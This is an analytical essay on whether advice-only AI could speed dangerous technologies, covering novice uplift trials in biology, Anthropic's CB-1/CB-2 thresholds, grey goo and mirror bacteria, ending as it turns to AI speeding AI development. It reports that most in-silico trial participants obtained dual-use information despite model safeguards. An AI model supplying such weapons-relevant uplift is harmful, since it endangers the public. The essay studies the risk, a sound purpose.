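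Part of his argument is that ideas have been scarcer than laboratory time. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is a reasonable argument that good advice could save decades in some cases. But a list of successes leaves out the equally clever ideas that turned out to be wrong, and scientists needed experiments to tell the right ideas from the wrong ones.

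Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue them at the same time. The yearly number of discoveries could then rise tenfold without any single project going ten times faster. Amodei doubted that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and people would have to get too many things right the first time. He described all this as guesswork, and the company he runs would profit if he were right.

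The AI he had in mind can act, for instance by ordering materials and controlling equipment. But he also wrote that it could do its work in biology by "simply telling humans which experiments to run", as the head of a laboratory instructs graduate students. An advice-only AI could do that too, but it could not supply extra workers. With a fixed number of technicians in a field, better advice can make each experiment more useful, but running ten times as many experiments takes more people or machines.

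Robots might do this physical work instead. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay, argued that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio tested a much simpler robot on the cloning task. One of GPT-5's early suggestions improved results 2.13-fold when the robot carried it out and 2.39-fold when human scientists did, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said in the CNN report on the enzyme dispute that robots were not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. If robots improve, advice will become more powerful even if nobody lets an AI act, because a person could read and approve each protocol and have a robot carry it out.

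Advice could also reduce the number of experiments if models can predict results well enough for people to skip some. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* gives a rough idea of progress. On a test of linking changes in real laboratory procedures to their outcomes, GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, scored 63.2 per cent, and the general model GPT-5.5 scored 55.8 per cent. OpenAI built the test from private data, so outsiders cannot easily check it. A model at that level might help a scientist decide which experiment to try first, but she would be unwise to skip an experiment based on its prediction alone.

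Missing data is harder to overcome by thinking. An AI can suggest what to measure and can find patterns in old measurements, as Claude did with the enzymes, but somebody still has to take new ones. Existing data can also be hard to use. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* warns that looking up a position in the wrong version of a genome can invalidate everything that follows, and that inconsistent labels can hide relevant records. People can fix such problems by organising their databases better, and an AI could help them plan this. Advice helps little when the obstacle is chaos, and it cannot remove limits set by the laws of physics.

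Institutions limit some people much more than others. A new medicine has to go through clinical trials, which can take years, and Amodei thought that much of this time is spent measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months. Someone developing a weapon in secret doesn't have to show that it is safe or wait for a regulator, so advice may affect a larger share of the work than it does for a medicine. But an attacker can't openly hire specialists, order from any supplier or send samples to an outside firm for testing, and all the laboratory projects above had experienced scientists to carry out what the model proposed.

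## How much do current models help people do dangerous biological work?

An attacker is unlikely to have a team of experienced scientists to carry out a model's suggestions, so researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. They call this uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. They have measured it most directly in biology, where a small group with the right skills could in principle kill a great many people. The worry is about advice in particular, and Anthropic's launch post for its model Claude Fable 5 described the risk as "information or advice" that malicious people could not have got elsewhere and that helps them do serious harm.

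### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares two groups of people who attempt the same tasks. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that any difference in ability between the groups is due to chance. Only one group can use AI models. The control group can still use the rest of the internet, because an attacker without AI would have search engines, textbooks and videos. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the models help.

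*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked alone, for hourly pay, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

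The 76 people in the control group could read online forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked email, messaging and every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group. Staff then told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

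Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Hong and colleagues chose five tasks modelled on rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Participants succeeded only if they passed a measured threshold on all three. The team registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial ended, but before anyone matched the results to the groups.

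The comparison between the groups is more informative than either group's success rate, because both groups worked under the same conditions. Neither rate is an estimate of a real attacker's chances. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, join the tasks together, and work with something far more dangerous. But an attacker could spend years on the work, while the participants had at most 156 hours.

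### What happened in the laboratory

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, with 68.8 per cent succeeding with models and 55.3 per cent without. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would have appeared about 6 per cent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent) and was statistically significant. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

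Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far each person got. They divided the four later tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of the group with models than of the other group got that far. They then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered.

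This result is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but it does not exclude a doubling or a small harmful effect. The uncertainty is greater for the full sequence, where the ratio of the success rate with models to the control group's rate was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The control group's rate was 6.6 per cent, so the rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 per cent to 17 per cent, a difference that would matter to a country with a hundred determined novices.

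The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. Its organisers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to finish. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

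Small gains at each step can multiply over a long task, as in the earlier ten-step example, but Hong and colleagues saw no sign of this. Using a statistical model, they estimated a gain of 1.32 times for the whole core sequence, slightly less than for a typical single task. However, nine completions in total are far too few to show whether the gains multiply.

Most specialists had expected a much larger effect. Biologists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) had forecast success rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), reported that several people had since somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought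 that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expected the risk to rise much less than fivefold because a novice also needs materials, equipment and a reason to try, and because novices are not the only people who could cause an outbreak.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the trial as confirmation that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. If lack of this skill is the main obstacle for novices, better advice will not help them much.

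In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that much of the trouble was bad advice. The researchers, from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and the think tank RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the group with models who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had asked for several pieces, and the notebooks showed that 27 people had used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Four more had the right pieces but used an unsuitable method.

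That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded at the hands-on part, a rate of 41 per cent rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count. If all 60 had started with a correct plan and had done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. This is probably too optimistic, because the people who ended up with a correct plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, it substantially weakens the idea that poor lab technique was the whole problem. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

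Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, and that the 2025 models did much worse on badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but in November 2026 they were still discussing such a trial as future work. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four leading models while it was running. METR has proposed a new trial every six months, but even then every result would be somewhat out of date.

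### Tests on a computer

Computer-based tests are much quicker to run than laboratory trials, and they have produced far more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were from the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with them as without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet. Almost 90 per cent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

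The multiplier is large partly because the novices scored so low without models. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique on the blog Thinking A.I.des, gives their accuracy as about 5 per cent without models and 17 per cent with them, so they still got most answers wrong. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, worked on the coding problems. The comparison with experts also favoured the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

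One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to develop to measure practical knowledge that is hard to find online. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Virologists with doctorates averaged only 22.1 per cent in their own areas of expertise, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8 per cent. By May 2026, the Hindustan Times reported, the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of leading virologists.

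Scores this low do not mean that virologists are wrong four times out of five in their daily work. Each question comes with between four and ten statements, and a correct answer has to identify all the true ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get a question with six statements right about 22 per cent of the time, because

0.78^6 ≈ 0.22

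At 92 per cent accuracy per statement, the score rises to about 61 per cent. The latest models' advantage on each piece of advice may therefore be much smaller than their advantage in the headline scores. How realistic the strict marking is depends on how easily a person in the lab could notice a mistake and try again.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has also tested people using models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It checked this in a real laboratory.

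This is consistent with the result of the Active Site trial, because someone who can write a workable procedure may still be unable to carry it out. The institute also reported, from internal studies, that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That is worrying, but it does not show that they would have failed without it. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the control group learned to grow human cells using only the internet, although the organisers had expected this to be difficult for beginners.

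### Why good test scores did not become good laboratory work

Experts write the questions in written tests clearly and include the right technical terms and observations. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. A novice who asks why the cells "look strange" gives the model much less information than a test question does.

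People also get less from a model than it can offer. Novices using models scored 28 per cent on the virology test, while o3 on its own scored 43.8 per cent. The novices had several models to choose from, but they evidently asked poor questions, rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on many of their tests.

In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although a photograph can show things that a beginner doesn't know how to describe. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to learn to handle a pipette or a flask by watching somebody than by reading. Over the eight weeks, belief in the models' usefulness fell among people who had them and rose among people who didn't.

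Some of these obstacles are likely to shrink. Newer models make fewer mistakes and depend less on carefully worded questions, and people are getting more used to working with them. The METR post raises the possibility that trials underestimate how much a model can help in real life, because developers may take months to build good tools around it and participants may be slow to learn how to use it. The need for manual skill will probably shrink more slowly.

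### People who already have the skills

A trained biologist has far fewer of these problems. She can ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one, so her main obstacle is more likely to be a lack of specialist knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why AI helped their novices so little but has sped up trained scientists' work in other studies. One such study is the cloning experiment by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, in which scientists carried out GPT-5's suggestions.

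In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, says the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. People who want to attack rarely have deep biological expertise and the resources to use it. Help for novices would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while help for experts would make a much smaller group more capable, perhaps including government weapons programmes. Small gains for a state programme could matter more than large gains for thousands of beginners who would still fail.

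There is much less evidence about how much models help experts. In February 2026, METR was still calling for researchers to begin piloting trials with them. Expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something. Such trials would also need stricter oversight, since experts who are good at the task might discover something dangerous. Most public claims about uplift for experts therefore come from the companies that develop the models.

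Anthropic has separate thresholds for the two kinds of user. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, says a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use previously developed chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons and much more capable users. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a change in that threshold's wording. The old wording referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but a model now crosses the threshold only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but under the new wording a model could give an expert team a great deal of help without crossing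 the threshold.

In June 2026, for example, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. In the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". HLTH (2026), a health industry news service, reported that Anthropic no longer considered its existing protections against bioweapons questions sufficient because it was concerned about such actors. The company began sending many biology questions put to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, to a less capable model.

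Anthropic made the CB-1 judgement as a precaution, not because anyone had watched novices build a weapon. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to build one. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using a model this capable. Anthropic has treated later models the same way. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and in September it also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model, with the same protections as Opus 5.

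Outside checks of these judgements have been limited. Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5 results mentions external testing by METR, but that testing supported the company's conclusions about AI research, not biology. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence for the later Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also judged to be below CB-2. Such a review can expose gaps in a company's argument, but it can't show whether the company measured correctly. MCNAIR noted that Anthropic relied heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human work. These evaluations are slow, which is a problem because, according to METR, AI companies have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

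The UK is building its own capacity for such tests. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab, set up in late 2026, that is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab should be able to examine claims that outsiders could previously only read about, but OpenAI and Anthropic could end up providing most of its funding, and it may have to criticise them.

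Capable organisations seem to be asking models for help. A Greek summary on enikos.gr of *New York Times* reporting in September 2026 describes requests about pathogens to Anthropic's models that apparently came from state laboratories abroad. Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons. The requests don't show that answers would have made a difference, and government laboratories also study pathogens to defend against them. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, said in the same coverage that models such as Claude had so far had a "relatively limited" net effect on biological risk.

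According to the same reporting, more of the danger comes from models that developers train directly on DNA and other biological data. In August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, Stanford and the Arc Institute announced that two such models had helped design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs had worked. These models only give advice, and a beginner could do little with their designs, but a well-equipped laboratory could test hundreds of them.

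## Could advice bring self-replicating nanotechnology within reach?

Nobody has built even a crude version of self-replicating nanotechnology, so anyone developing it would have to start almost from nothing, whereas someone who wants a biological weapon can start from existing organisms. People who worry about AI have still used such nanotechnology as an example for decades, because a machine that copies itself could turn one good design into a worldwide disaster.

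### Drexler's assemblers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a molecular assembler, a device that would build objects piece by piece by guiding reactive molecules together at exactly the right place. Chemists normally mix vast numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler expected assemblers to make almost anything with complete precision and no pollution, and he later called the technology molecular manufacturing.

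An assembler would itself consist of molecules, so one assembler could in principle build another. It would then be a replicator, a machine or organism that makes copies of itself from material around it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such devices, quotes the example that Drexler used to show how quickly they could multiply. He assumed a replicator of a billion atoms that adds a million atoms a second, and so copies itself in a thousand seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. If every copy starts copying too, the number doubles each time, and after n doublings there are

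N = 2^n

machines. Ten hours contain 36 periods of a thousand seconds, and 2^36 is about 69 billion. One machine working alone would have made 36 copies in the same time.

If the machines are mostly carbon, those 69 billion would together weigh little more than a milligram. But if they kept copying themselves at the same rate, they would outweigh all the carbon in living things after about another 19 hours. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the living world to dust within days, a scenario that became known as grey goo. He also warned that people could not risk certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers.

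### Energy, materials and heat

Replicators can keep doubling only while they have material to consume. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first serious attempt to calculate how fast they could consume the biosphere. Freitas started with a machine of about 70 million atoms, much smaller than Drexler's, which might copy itself in 100 seconds. If its descendants always had enough material within reach, they would need only about two hours to consume the biosphere.

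Ordinary rock has too little carbon and usable energy to feed such machines, so Freitas assumed that they would get both from living things. Some elements are scarce even in living things. The designs of the time used up to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but the human body contains only about 0.2 per cent. A machine that has to wait for sulphur could take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, though a better design might need less sulphur. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would also need almost a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point.

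By Freitas's reckoning, waste heat limits the speed of replication more than scarcity or distance does. Breaking down living matter and rebuilding it as machinery releases energy, most of it in the last doubling, when half the material is still left to convert. The Earth can get rid of the extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more of it into space. The shortest time the last doubling can take without exceeding an average surface temperature T is therefore

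t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

where E is the heat released, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Freitas assumed that the machines would waste about 100 million joules for each kilogram they built, which makes E about 5 × 10²³ joules. A planet 4°C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. Dividing one by the other gives about 20 months.

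Faster machines would make the planet hotter. If they could tolerate an average temperature just below the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days. The heat would not stop the machines, but it would make them easy to detect, and Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would give people time to respond. He considered people's readiness to stop the machines more important than any physical limit. But the early warning depends on the machines wasting energy. Drexler had argued that chemical assembly could in theory use a thousandth as much energy. The last doubling could then take about a quarter of an hour, with the temperature still below boiling point. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, also questioned his assumption that all the heat would hold the machines back.

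These calculations assume that somebody has built a working replicator. Freitas thought that building one would take a long, deliberate effort, because it would have to digest many kinds of living matter. He thought one was highly unlikely to appear by accident. An AI that only slipped a mistake into a factory design would probably not produce grey goo. A person would have to work for years with the aim of building a machine that could live in the wild.

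### Could anyone build an assembler?

The best-known critic of Drexler's idea was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In 2001 he argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. To control a reaction, the machine would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once, but there would be no room for all the fingers, and the atoms would stick to them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men debated this and many other points.

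Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without help. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, have no fingers either, and neither do ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work in water, and that water-based life cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant to do similar chemistry without water, he was relying on a field that had "eluded us for centuries".

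Drexler then described a factory with no enzymes or cells. Conveyors would carry molecules to mechanical arms, which would press them together in the right position thousands of times and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but rarely the one you want, because many atoms have to move in just the right way. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

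That last point is the real disagreement, and only experiments could settle it. Smalley showed that one version of the assembler would fail, and he had good reasons to expect trouble with the others, but he didn't prove that they were impossible. He also treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow. Drexler said that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but it is much easier for a design to survive criticism on paper than to work in a laboratory.

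Drexler had asked for an independent review, and the US Congress had ordered a study of a related question, whether manufacturing could use self-assembly, in which molecules settle into a structure by themselves, as water does when it freezes. The National Research Council published the resulting study, *Molecular Self-Assembly*, in 2006 as part of the National Academies' review of American nanotechnology research. The committee judged self-assembly feasible for materials and moderately complex devices, and then considered Drexler's more ambitious proposals.

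The committee found that his arguments used accepted science but described devices nobody could yet make. Some of the structures might be easy to build, but only with "tools that do not yet exist". A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might become, or which line of research would lead to them. It did not call the idea impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could carry out experiments.

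One of the committee's concerns was error. If each step in building a machine fails with probability e, the chance that a machine with n steps has no errors is

(1 − e)^n

Drexler's replicator has a billion atoms. If it places them one at a time and makes one mistake per billion, about 37 per cent of the copies are perfect. If faulty copies do nothing, ten hours then produce about 80,000 machines, instead of the 69 billion that perfect copying would produce. At one mistake per hundred million, fewer than one copy in 20,000 is perfect, and the population hardly grows. Real machines could tolerate some misplaced atoms, and Drexler planned to include spare parts. Living cells show that accurate copying is possible, but they rely on elaborate error correction.

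### Factories that cannot live in the wild

By 2004 Drexler himself thought the fear of grey goo had become a distraction. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised their message: machines that do not copy themselves can do the job more simply and efficiently.

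The factory Drexler had described to Smalley fits on a desk and can make the parts of another factory, but like a machine shop, it depends on people for power, purified chemicals and instructions. A country could keep doubling its number of factories even though none of them could run on its own outdoors. A device that finds its own fuel and raw materials and carries its own tools and computer would be harder to build and worse at making things, so a manufacturer would have no reason to want one.

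This removes most of the reason to expect an accidental catastrophe, but it does little to prevent deliberate harm. Someone with a cheap, precise factory could make large numbers of weapons, and might eventually use it to develop a free-living replicator. Drexler told Smalley that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would effectively disarm itself. If officials believed this, they might act on an AI's advice for the same reason scientists joined the Manhattan Project, even if none of them wanted to make a replicator.

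### What advice could shorten

Drexler proposed building his factory in stages. Self-assembly would first produce simple molecular machines that work in liquid. These would give some control over where reactions happen, which would make it possible to build better machines. Every stage involves both thinking and physical work, but the mix varies greatly from one to the next.

| Obstacle | What advice could shorten | What people would still have to do |
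|---|---|---|
| Finding reactions that work when a machine positions the molecules | Modelling many candidates and rejecting the poor ones | Try the rest in a laboratory |
| Making the first positioning tools | Designing the tools and the order in which to make them | Build them with the less precise tools they already have |
| Keeping out stray molecules | Choosing chemical "caps" that protect a site until it is needed | Produce very pure materials or maintain an extreme vacuum |
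| Preventing errors from accumulating | Designing checks and spare parts | Measure how often real devices fail |
| Going from one device to trillions | Planning the layout and flow of materials | Build, run and repair the equipment |

The third row comes from working papers published by the Foresight Institute (2007), which Drexler co-founded. Designers can make the problem easier, but somebody still has to purify the materials.

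Positioning tools are probably the hardest obstacle, because people need precise tools to make precise tools. Scientists can already move single atoms with a scanning probe, a needle so sharp that its tip may end in one atom. By 2004 a group connected with an Australian quantum computing project had used one to place individual phosphorus atoms in silicon. But the work was slow and difficult, and the National Research Council said such experiments were very far from mass production. It estimated that if the smallest features on computer chips kept halving every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. Better advice might help people choose a faster method, but they would still need the machines to carry it out.

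Researchers have made more progress on the first stage, molecular machines that work in liquid. Three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making molecules with parts that move on command, and David Baker won half of the 2024 prize for designing new proteins on a computer. AI now does much of that design work, as in the binder project described earlier.

A bacterial ribosome is a molecular machine made of about 55 different proteins and some RNA, and under the right conditions its parts will assemble themselves in a test tube. To design a machine with 55 new protein parts, an engineer would have to test about 275 designs if one in five worked, as with the binders. A commercial laboratory could easily test that many. But a binder only has to stick to its target, while the parts of a machine also have to move, let go at the right moment and fit one another. The designers could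 not test most of that until they had all the parts.

Such a machine would also work in water, where Smalley's objection still applies. Proteins might help people take the first step towards Drexler's factory without giving them a way to do the dry, diamond-like chemistry of the later steps. AI protein design is therefore good evidence that advice can shorten one kind of design work, but it does little to show that anybody is close to an assembler.

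A forum post called *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that all this hardly matters, because combinations of living things and ordinary machines could also multiply quickly, and larger self-copying machines would have much the same effects. This may be true in the very long run, but speed matters a great deal. A set of automated factories that takes a year to copy itself would need 36 years for 36 doublings, and people would notice long before the end. The post is also about an AI that builds things for itself without human industry. An advice-only AI would need people to build the first factories and keep supplying whatever the factories lacked.

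### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium is a more plausible self-replicator. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse. It could not evolve from existing life, because every large molecule would have to flip at once, but scientists might one day make one.

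In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could use fewer nutrients, but enough nutrients are identical to their mirror images to support growth in many places, including inside animals. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain, and nobody can test it directly without making mirror bacteria.

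There is much less doubt that a mirror bacterium would work than that Drexler's replicator would. Left alone with suitable food, it should behave exactly like the natural bacterium it was copied from. But it would be hard to make. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts, so Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to make a mirror one was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of the group gave rougher figures in an interview published by Stanford University (2024). Mark Davis thought people might have the knowledge in 10 or 20 years, and Drew Endy put the cost of an attempt at about $500 million.

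Those figures are expert guesses and almost two years old. So far, the public record shows more movement towards restraint than towards a working organism. Ecoticias reports that a summit in February 2025, the Spirit of Asilomar, issued an appeal about mirror life. More than a hundred scientists later met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris for the first conference on the subject. According to Stanford CISAC's *The Possible Peril of Engineered 'Mirror Life'*, David Relman, a microbiologist who took part, said he and his colleagues had hoped to find a fatal flaw in their reasoning but could not. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that mirror life was still strictly hypothetical in July 2026, but that preventing it was proving harder than one might think.

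Researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham have also proposed a way to detect mirror life. They would attach fluorescent markers to structures inside cells and measure a twist in the light the markers give off, which would reveal the handedness of the molecules. According to UA.News' *Scientists propose method for detecting mirror life*, they could test the principle on ordinary cells but have not yet demonstrated a working detector. Adamala and colleagues think that no available countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria once they had spread through the wild, so detection would help less than it might with grey goo.

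Some of the people who issued the warning had once hoped to create mirror organisms themselves. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that many who attended a US National Science Foundation meeting on the subject had changed their minds five years later. Their experience resembles Wentworth's story of the fusion generator, in which a well-meaning inventor overlooks what his invention could do. The biologists had time to notice the danger because the work was slow. If advice had cut those years to months, they might have found a way to make mirror organisms before they recognized the danger, although an AI that was good at finding hazards might also have warned them sooner.

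It is much less clear whether AI advice would speed up this project. Natural bacteria already provide most of the design, so the remaining work is largely chemistry and assembly that nobody has mastered. Adamala and colleagues attribute recent progress to better ways of making mirror molecules and to research on artificial cells, and do not mention AI. Advice might still help a well-funded team solve technical problems faster, but it would help novices like those in the uplift trial far less.

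### How much the example proves

Grey goo strongly supports only one of the four premises, that what people make could cause catastrophic harm, and only if somebody can build an assembler. Nobody has built one in 40 years, which could mean that Smalley was right about the chemistry or that nobody has made the long, coordinated effort that Drexler said it would need.

The premise about the bottleneck is harder to judge. Suppose such an effort would take 30 years, including ten for design. By the bottleneck formula, perfect, instant design would save only those ten years. But if the effort has never started because nobody knows which route would work, an AI that identified one could make the project possible. The National Research Council said in 2006 that it could not predict the best route, so this possibility deserves some weight. People would still have to believe the AI, pay for the laboratories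 and spend years building tools, and they could stop at any stage.

Mirror bacteria are a better example than self-replicating nanotechnology, because few experts doubt that they could exist and the danger requires no new physics or chemistry. But the AI's contribution looks smaller, since the main obstacles are in the laboratory. Neither case shows that an honest adviser could soon cause a catastrophe by itself. AI research is a better example than either, because most of the work is thinking and writing code, and the tools are already in place.

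## Does advice speed up AI development itself?

A company could keep its most capable AI advice-only and still end up with an AI that acts. Suppose a researcher asks the model for a better way to train its successor. She reads the answer, checks the code and starts the training run herself, so nothing happens without her choice. The successor is more capable, and the advice-only restriction doesn't cover what people build with the model's help. The company, or a rival she later works for, can therefore connect the successor to scaffolding that lets it run software and spend money.

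Thousands of people already work on more capable AI, and several companies sell agents. More capable systems are therefore possible without advice from AI, but that advice could bring them sooner and leave people less time to learn how to control them. The effect could compound, because a better model may give better advice about building the next one.

### Programmers with AI help

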